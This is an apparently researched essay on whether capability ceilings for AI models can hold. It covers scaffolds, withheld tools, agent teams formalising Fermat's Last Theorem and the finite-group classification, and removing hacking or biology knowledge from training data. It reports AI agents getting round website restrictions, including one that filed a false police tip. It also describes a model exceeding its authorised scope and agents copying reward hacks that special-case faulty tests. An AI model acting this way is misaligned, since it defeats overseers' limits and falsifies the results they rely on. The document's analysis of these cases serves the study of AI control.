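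A 2021 experiment at OpenAI provides the numbers for an example. Cobbe and colleagues, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a model with 6 billion weights write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem. A second model, which they had trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best one. The pair did slightly better than a model with 175 billion weights that gave a single answer. Both sizes came from the GPT-3 family, whose members OpenAI trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size:

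CEG ≈ 175 / 6 ≈ 29

The technique improved results on these problems about as much as a 29-fold increase in training compute would have. However, writing 100 solutions takes much more compute than writing one, and there is no reason to expect the same gain on tasks where a second model can't recognise a correct answer.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own but collected published results for five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, selecting among several solutions, and generating data for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and some had one above 20. MIRI's proposed treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP but would not count scaffolding toward that cap. With a scaffold that had a CEG of 5, a model trained at the cap would perform like one trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, about as much as gpt-oss-120B took.

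These figures are now mostly out of date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that nearly all the techniques date from 2022 and 2023. It cites a newer, informal estimate from Anthropic that such improvements together triple efficiency each year, on top of a roughly threefold annual gain from better training algorithms. If both continued under a cap on training compute, effective compute would grow about ninefold a year rather than threefold. Growth would be slower under MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict the further training that produces part of the extra gain.

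Nobody outside the companies can calculate a CEG for the ARC-AGI-3 adapter, because that requires knowing the training compute of several leading models. The release dates allow a cruder comparison. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, scored 62.7% on the leaderboard games without those settings. The two sets of games differ in difficulty, but the settings probably gained OpenAI less than two months of progress on this test, at a time when its models were improving unusually fast.

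### Scaffolds that newer models no longer need

Developers also train new models to do what older ones needed scaffolds and prompts to do, such as work step by step. A factor measured on an old model therefore can't simply be multiplied by a newer model's gains.

In 2024 a group at Princeton built SWE-agent, a programming scaffold that gave models special commands for viewing, searching and editing files, because models then handled an ordinary command line badly. A year later the group released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code whose only tool is the ordinary command line. It solved about 65% of a standard set of 500 real programming problems. The developers wrote that better models had made much of the earlier machinery unnecessary.

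Something similar may be starting on ARC-AGI-3. The gap between the two harnesses shrank from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The score with memory was already at the maximum, so the whole change came from a higher score with the standard harness. Better notes may be one reason. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra had invented a compact notation for its games, recording objects, coordinates and unfinished plans in a few symbols, and that its notes were more precise than those of other models.

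The gain from a scaffold may therefore be largest for models of intermediate capability. A weak model can't make use of a good memory, and a very strong one needs only a few notes. AISI's tests of token budgets have so far shown newer models gaining more from large budgets, but not a decline in gains among the strongest models. A fixed safety margin for future scaffolds, based on measurements of an older model, could be too large or too small.

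The contest entries show how much a weaker model can still gain. Frieder's system runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that he compressed to fit on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 in nine hours, without internet access. ARC Prize lists another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, at 5.81% in October, but the comparison is loose because the contest used different games and Frieder also used extra training in one of the selected entries. He attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training, none of them decisive, which would leave a regulator with no single component to ban.

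### Withholding tools as a ceiling

If tools make a model more capable, a government or company could try to limit its capability by withholding them. Deployment could keep growing, since any number of people could use a model that answers questions but can't run code, keep files or visit websites.

ARC Prize applies a small version of this rule in its own tests. By default, it gives models no code execution or web search, and it promises to declare any exception in public configuration files. Such a rule is easy to check when the scaffold is public. A company's internal scaffold is harder to inspect because it is ordinary software that engineers change every day, and an inspector would have to examine the running software, not just a published description.

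Without the provider's memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points lower on the test, so withholding them did limit that model. But OpenAI's models still went from 0.43% in the spring to 70.3% in November without those features. A limit on tools would not have stopped this rise, because it came from new weights. A ban on training would not stop improvements to the software, so either limit would hold better if combined with the other.

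Even without tools, a model can rely on a user to carry out its instructions. The user can copy a program out of a chat window, run it and paste back the error message. This is slow, but it may be fast enough for one important task. Withholding tools therefore limits the number of tasks a model can do at a given cost more than it limits the hardest task the model can help with.

### Would anyone accept a model that only advises?

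The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such a restriction would be unstable. He used "tool AIs" to mean systems that only predict, classify or advise while people take every action, and "agent AIs" to mean systems that act by themselves.

His first reason is economic. Someone must read the advice, approve it and carry it out, which takes time and money. Heron, the invented model that repairs payroll software, fixes 120,000 faults a day. If an engineer had to spend five minutes approving each repair, the approvals would take 10,000 hours a day, or 1,250 engineers working eight-hour days. A competitor that let its model apply the repairs directly would avoid almost all of that work.

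Branwen's second reason is that systems able to act also become better at thinking. A system that chooses actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult a database or run a program. The same methods train it to do all of these things. Restricting a system's actions would therefore make it less intelligent as well as less useful, and its users would lose to competitors.

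The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the opposing case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people mostly want particular tasks done, and that developers can meet this demand with many services, each with a bounded task, a budget and an end point. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another test their strength, and a third estimate their cost. Other services could develop new ones as needed. Together, they could cover as wide a range of work as a general agent, without any single system pursuing broad, long-term goals.

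Drexler and Branwen disagree mainly about whether a more autonomous system would do the same work much better. Branwen's point about slow human approval does not count against a Drexler-style service, which can act as long as its task and resources are bounded. So far, Branwen has been right about the direction of the market, since companies now sell agents that write code and use computers. ARC-AGI-3 partly supports his second argument, because models played better when they could build on their own earlier work and, in PRO-LONG, chose which tools to build. Drexler's prediction of many specialised systems looks weaker, as one general model now plays the games, writes software and proves theorems. But people still apply his advice about bounds when they run that model. A scaffold can give it one task, a few tools and a time limit, then end the session.

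Neither argument settles whether a legal ceiling on tools could work. Branwen describes what competitors do when each is free to choose, and a rule that covered all of them would remove much of the competitive pressure. Drexler's bounds limit what one system may do on its own, but they would not cap capability, since he expected the services to reach superhuman ability in their fields. The bounds might still satisfy someone worried about an AI system taking control.

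### A missing tool and a forbidden one

"No internet access" can mean two different arrangements. In the first, the scaffold contains no program that connects to the internet, and the machine has no connection. If the model writes a request to open a website, nothing happens. In the second, the connection exists, but the model has instructions either to avoid using it or to visit only certain sites. This limit holds only if the model follows the instructions.

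A middle option is a barrier outside the model, such as a filter that blocks every site not on a list. This does not depend on the model behaving well, but the barrier must have no gaps, and a capable model may find some that the barrier's builders missed.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, reports that its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. These occurred both in evaluations and when Anthropic's staff were using the model. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case from July, according to *Fortune*, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained that nobody detected and reported it for two months.

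The incidents are good evidence that a restriction can fail even when the developer runs the model itself, and the police case shows that the failure can go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The list doesn't show how often such incidents occur, because it leaves out how many tasks Claude completed without one.

The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations instead of relying on Claude to stay within limits online. This should prevent a repeat during evaluations, but it makes them somewhat less realistic. A model may do better or worse on copied or invented websites than on real ones, which makes the elicitation gap for such tasks harder to estimate. The suspension covered only evaluations, so it did not limit what customers' agents could reach.

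Newer models may be better at keeping to instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products. GPT-6 Astra never did, although a score of zero does not rule out rare failures.

Rare failures matter more as deployment grows. If a model breaks an instruction in a share q of its tasks and does n tasks a day, the expected number of breaches a day is q × n. With q at one in 100,000, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would see about one breach every three months. At ten million tasks a day, it would see about 100 breaches a day with the same model and instructions. Removing a tool entirely avoids this problem because additional copies of the model can't use it either.

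Ansari makes a related distinction between controls inside a model, such as trained refusals, and controls on the platform that runs it. Fine-tuning can remove the controls inside the model and leave the platform's in place. But the person who fine-tunes an open-weight model may also own the platform. According to Faisal, all the winning systems in the 2026 ARC contests are open source and run offline. Anyone who downloads one gets the memory and code execution along with the model, and can add the internet connection that the contest left out.

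## Many copies working at once: agent teams and large mathematical proofs

A company that is not allowed to retrain a model can still run more copies of it. Usually the copies serve separate customers, so adding copies only increases output. In August and October 2026, two companies instead gave dozens of copies a single job: rewriting a famous mathematical proof so that a computer could check every step.

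Both used Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones and a few axioms. Rewriting a proof this way is called formalisation. It is slow because proofs written for people skip steps that readers can fill in, while Lean requires every step. Any background theory missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, must also be formalised, and Mathlib covers only a small part of published mathematics.

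### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians expected it to take years to formalise the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In August 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set dozens of Claude agents to work on it. Anthropic reported the following month that they had finished in 11 days and written 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

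In several earlier failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded only after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had helped build. DAPLab (2026), the group's laboratory, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel.

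The unit of work on Prove2Me is a card, which holds one statement and, later, its proof. Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. One agent posts B and C as new cards and proves A assuming both are true. Other agents then take B and C, and split them further if they are still too hard. A counts as proved once every card beneath it has a proof.

A false statement high in the tree could waste days of work, so other agents usually checked a card before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that these checks caught several errors. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had checked only by argument, before any agent had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

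Prove2Me checks each proof separately, against the statements it relies on, so the staff still had to check that the pieces fitted together. The next morning they recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later they built the whole tree as one project. Two outside checking programs then confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement and that the proof was logically valid.

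People supplied very little mathematics during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities, as when Peng wrote "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

The agents duplicated a good deal of each other's work. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files also appear elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents also proved the largest intermediate theorems only in the special cases they needed, so mathematicians cannot use them as general results.

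### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, chose a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the indivisible pieces that make up all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff had formalised the proof in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

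*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of how the work ran. Axiom started on 1 October with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. From the next day, agents claimed tasks through the issue tracker on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Some agents broke theorems into parts or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements and merged code.

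Early on, agents often proved something other than what the project needed. An agent asked to prove that a certain kind of group has some property would add an assumption that made the proof easy. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid given the assumption, but nobody had proved the assumption. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such proofs.

Checking code also became slower than writing it. A change to a basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that relied on it, so the engineers built a shared store of results that Lean had already confirmed. On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day and completed only one milestone. The remaining problems contained many smaller ones that nobody had separated, and the agents could not tell how close they were to finishing. Axiom then divided the work into smaller tasks and made the agents explain how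 the pieces would combine.

People did more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, including engineers and mathematicians. They gave the agents an initial plan drawn from 139 papers and books. The project also reused about 1.2 million lines of Lean from an earlier formalisation.

The agents found errors in the published proof as well. Most were minor, but Axiom considered 34 noteworthy. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by the mathematician John Walter, where the agents found a counterexample to one step. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976 provided the key idea for a way round the gap. The agents then stated and proved a new theorem to complete the argument. Axiom's mathematicians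 later found a shorter argument that did not need the theorem.

### What the known proofs supplied

In both projects, the agents translated proofs that people had already found. Those proofs gave good reason to believe that each main statement was true and provable. They also showed what to prove next, which is often the hardest thing to work out in research.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic that its result was an extraordinary achievement in formalisation, but according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks it tells us nothing about mathematics. Anthropic similarly distinguishes this project from AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, because that work produced new mathematics. AI systems can therefore do more than formalise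 known proofs, but the two projects don't show whether adding copies helps to find a proof that nobody knows.

The repair of Walter's argument is the closest either project came to testing this. It is weak evidence that running many copies helps, because the key idea came from a human expert's earlier work.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

Copies can also all attempt the same problem instead of dividing it up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the n attempts are independent, then

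chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy of a model independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 500 copies with the same weights solves it is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%.

Somebody still has to identify a correct answer. On average, about five of the 500 answers will be right, so one picked at random has a 1% chance of being right, the same as with a single copy. An imperfect check helps only partly. If it accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones, it passes about five right answers and ten wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right only about a third of the time.

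Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well because Lean automatically rejects invalid proofs. But Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running some tests on AI-written Lean code before trusting it. Axiom's experience with added assumptions is one reason to do so. Lean has also had a bug that could have let an invalid proof through.

Repeated attempts don't help on a task with p = 0, but an evaluator cannot easily tell such a task from one where p is merely small. After 500 attempts with no successes, a success rate of up to about 0.6% is still plausible, and at that rate 5,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. An evaluator who can run only hundreds of attempts therefore cannot rule out that a user running many thousands of copies would succeed.

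The formula also fails when the copies make the same errors. Suppose p is 2% for half of a set of tasks and zero for the other half, because the second half requires a fact the model never learned. The average is still 1%, but 500 copies will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the tasks instead of the 99.3% the formula gives. METR's results for its GPT-5 agent showed this kind of split on real tasks. A team that mixes different models, as Axiom's did, should share fewer errors, though models trained on similar data will still share some.

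### Steps that have to wait

When copies divide a job, some steps cannot begin until others have finished. If a share s of the work has to happen in order and n copies split the rest evenly, the job speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the steps of a job that must happen in order limit how much extra copies can speed it up. Suppose a company wants agents to move its payroll to new software, and one agent would need 100 days. Designing the new database and making the final switch take 20 of those days and must happen in order. The other 80 days go to converting records, which any number of agents can share. Ten copies would finish in 20 + 8 = 28 days, and 80 copies in 21. No number of copies could finish in less than 20 days, so the speed-up never exceeds fivefold. To shorten the 20 days, the company would need a faster or better model, or better tools.

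The FormaTheoria system formalised parts of the classification before Axiom did. Testa (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, describes how it finds the results a theorem depends on, formalises them and has them reviewed. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, at most 1/4.2, or 24%, of the work can have been sequential. The system made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time to avoid conflicts.

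One of FormaTheoria's proofs used 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depends on, even an unlimited number of agents could finish the proof only about 66 times as fast as one agent (30,298/458).

Having a known proof loosens this limit. An agent on Prove2Me can prove A from B and C before anyone has proved B or C, because the textbook already states B and C. In the Fermat project, two of the deepest parts stayed unproved until the last evening. When an agent proved the final missing statement, the whole proof was complete within seconds, because agents had already written the proofs that depended on it. In research on an open problem, people often learn what to prove next only by finishing the current step, so much more of the work has to happen in order and extra copies save less time.

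### Teams compared with single agents

Neither proof project included a comparison with one agent working alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on six benchmarks, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team:

- independent, where agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them
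- centralised, where a lead agent hands out the work and checks it
- decentralised, where agents discuss the task as equals
- hybrid, which has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to each other

Every set-up had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The comparison covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and set-up, with at most four agents per team. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

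| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
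| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could study regulation and news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, before a lead agent combined the findings. They did worst on PlanCraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were quick to look up. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages.

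Averaged over all benchmarks and types of team, the change was −0.3%. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The tendency is loose, since a team still gained a little on WorkBench, where the single agent was well above that level. Their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

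The equal budgets make the comparison fair but less informative about a capability ceiling. Someone who wanted more from a model with frozen weights would give each new copy a full budget, as both proof projects could, rather than divide one agent's budget among four. Kim and colleagues measured whether coordination is a good use of a fixed amount of computing, and their results may understate what a large team can do with more computing. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

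Later work has mostly been sceptical of teams. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced the members of a team with a library of written skills for a single agent. The single agent performed nearly as well as the team with far fewer tokens, but it began to choose the wrong skills when the library grew too large, especially when the skills resembled each other. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) studied agents that work with a user, which earlier scaling studies had left out, and concluded that designers should have to show that a team is worth having.

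### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies in a team also influence each other, which makes their errors even less independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. Each problem came with tests visible to the agent, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

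Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then let agents with the same weights read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic label marked any code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code may still have helped them, because it showed how to pass the faulty test.

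Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

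These rates probably do not apply to agent teams in general. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about four-fifths of the 20,111 agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But for several models, the comparisons between records with and without an accepted cheat are strong evidence that one agent's conduct can change another's.

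Such influence weakens any safeguard that relies on copies checking each other. If ten agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, the chance of six or more cheating on the same problem would be about 1 in 50,000. If all ten had seen an accepted cheat and cheated at the 94% rate, at least six would almost certainly cheat, and a majority vote would approve the wrong code.

A team of agents that cheats on the visible tests gets a higher score without being able to do anything new, so inspectors who rely on that score could wrongly conclude that the team had broken a capability ceiling. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

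### More of the same work, or work of a new kind

The Fermat agents produced about six billion output tokens and proved some 30,300 theorems, an average of roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem. Many of the individual proofs were therefore ordinary tasks for a single agent. The team finished in 11 days, whereas one copy writing 100 tokens a second would have needed almost two years to produce the same output.

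By METR's way of counting, the extra copies mainly added speed, since 30,000 small proofs would not give the model a longer time horizon than one would. This count understates the project because the agents also had to choose the pieces and fit them together. The failed attempts suggest that this ability depended heavily on Prove2Me. A single agent with the same shared tree might have finished eventually, but nobody has tried this.

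Whether greater speed undermines a ceiling depends on the ceiling's purpose. A school system that wants time to adapt may not mind if old models do familiar work faster. A government worried about cyberattacks might mind a great deal, since an attacker who can search a thousand programs for known kinds of flaw in a week is more dangerous than one who needs ten years. Speed also matters when copies do AI research, because a large amount of ordinary engineering could help produce a stronger model.

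A limit on the number of copies per customer would be hard to enforce because customers could pool their accounts. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions, whose agents worked together only through Prove2Me. In three days the agents formalised Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Under Aguirre's speed limit, such agents would count as one system, but an inspector would first have to discover that they were working together.

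Extra copies are most useful when people have already worked out what needs doing and a machine can check the results. Nine days after announcing the classification, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which translates a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. To show that adding copies can by itself produce a new kind of work, researchers would have to give one copy and a large team the same tools and the same total number of tokens, set both to work on unsolved problems, and find that the team solved some that the single copy could not, however long it ran.

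## Removing knowledge from a model and training it back in: Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models

Limits on tokens, tools or copies work only if someone controls the computers that run the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so any ceiling has to be built into the weights. One way to do this is to leave a dangerous subject out of the training data and hope the model still improves at everything else.

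Kimi K3.1 Pro is the successor to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company launched the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

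### A cut of nine and a half points

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training (a stage after the first large round of training) and to a group of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

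Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. An agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run any instructions the agent chooses.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
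| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3; without the removal, it would have scored 57 points higher.

More attempts would probably close part of the remaining gap. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, and the released model would need a little over four attempts to match what the other version did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the number of attempts needed is probably higher, but a user with a large computing budget can make many attempts.

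Anyone could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash instead, which further limited the effect of the removal. The best open-weight score in this comparison fell from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half as much as the score of Moonshot's own model.

According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid extending the frontier with an open release. It was not trying to reduce the skill to a low level. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released three months or more earlier. It also thinks open models are useful to defenders too, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. A rule of this kind sets a delay, because the level it permits for open models rises whenever closed models improve.

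The removal may also have had so little effect because it came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot cut material from the later stages, so the model could still build on whatever K3 had learned about software flaws in pre-training.

### Outside tests of the two Kimi models

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports results for the released model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's older ones. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range.

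The result fits Moonshot's description of its model as some months behind the leading closed models. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, but warned that this did not predict whether they would reproduce the large jumps of spring 2026. K3.1 Pro has largely reproduced those jumps, and AISI thinks the lag has stayed about the same.

AISI had no unfiltered version to compare, so its test can't show how much ability the removal took away. Moonshot's in-house percentages are also a poor guide to performance elsewhere. In a joint American and British test, NIST, the US standards agency, found that the older Kimi K3 took full control of the target program in 0 of 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20. On Moonshot's own test, where success also meant running arbitrary code, K3 solved a third of the tasks. Moonshot's test is probably easier, perhaps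 because of the hints, so the released model's 81% may overstate what it could do against other targets.

### Facts are easier to remove than skills

Suppose a developer removed every document containing a certain town's postcodes from a model's training data. The model would not know the postcodes, because it could not work them out from anything else. If the developer instead removed every program that sorts invoices by date, the model would still write one when asked, because it had learned about sorting, dates and invoices from other material.

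Exploiting a software flaw is more like the invoice example. An agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unusual input, test a guess and revise it when the test fails. Ordinary debugging requires all of this, and Moonshot did not remove debugging. To remove the ability to exploit flaws completely, it would probably have had to remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers.

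Many dangerous abilities combine factual knowledge and general reasoning. Developers can leave a laboratory procedure out of the training data, but finding out why an experiment failed also takes general reasoning. Filtering should therefore work best where the missing facts are hard to deduce and the user cannot easily look them up.

### Leaving biology out from the start

The most thorough public experiment on filtering training data concerned factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all the data, and others on data without the biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

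The filter had two stages. The first needed little computing and kept any document with fewer than two words from a list of technical terms, which accounted for more than 90% of the documents. A small neural network, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model.

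In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second filtering stage and removed every document the word list had caught. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage and 9% from a shorter final stage. They preferred losing some harmless biology to missing dangerous material.

They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions themselves are harmless, but they stand in for knowledge that could be dangerous. The original test was a poor measure because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. The team therefore made two better versions. For the first, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which had 1,076 questions, they never showed the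 model the options together and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version and scored between chance and the unfiltered model on the first. Their scores on law, history, everyday reasoning and other subjects were not noticeably lower. However, these models were small by current standards, and answering questions is very different from planning and carrying out laboratory work.

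### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still did poorly on the biology questions. In earlier studies, the safeguards that developers usually add after training had failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

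This is a large improvement, but the attack was cheap. It ran for 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The fine-tuning text was about 1/1,800 as long as the text used to train the model. An attacker with a million dollars could run a much larger attack, and the experiment does not show that the knowledge would stay out.

The resistance also comes from the model's ignorance, which ends when someone supplies the information. The filtered models did well on an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each presented with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the passages without the model, so the model might add little in those cases. That reply is fair where one passage holds the whole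 answer, but weaker where someone needs help combining many sources.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

Other methods, which researchers often call unlearning, let the model learn everything and then try to make the dangerous knowledge unusable. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which trains a small set of extra weights. These weights leave the model's internal activity unchanged when it processes harmless text, but scramble that activity when the text is about the forbidden subject, so the model cannot use its knowledge of that subject.

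Circuit breaking and filtering failed on different tests:

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without an attack | Chance level on the stricter version | Low scores, slightly better than filtering on multiple choice |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on the forbidden subject | Mostly holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much earlier |
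| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Mostly holds |
| Fine-tuning and answer supplied together | Fails | Fails |

The second row matters for ordinary deployment because a hospital that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own records might remove the safeguard without meaning to. According to earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues cite, this can happen because fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability underneath, so a little more fine-tuning can uncover it.

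A model with both defences resisted several kinds of attack that got past either one alone, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning the model and then giving it the answers along with the questions. The team also tried adding false biology to the training data to teach the model wrong facts, but this often raised its scores. They suspect that the false texts made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

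Outsiders can test how much a published model knows, but they can't tell from its weights what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Moonshot's comparison of the model with and without the removal was unusually informative by that standard, though outsiders can't repeat it without the unfiltered version.

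### OpenAI plays the attacker

If someone can train knowledge back in, a developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how capable an attacker could make it. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused dangerous requests, which shows little about what a model could do after others retrain it.

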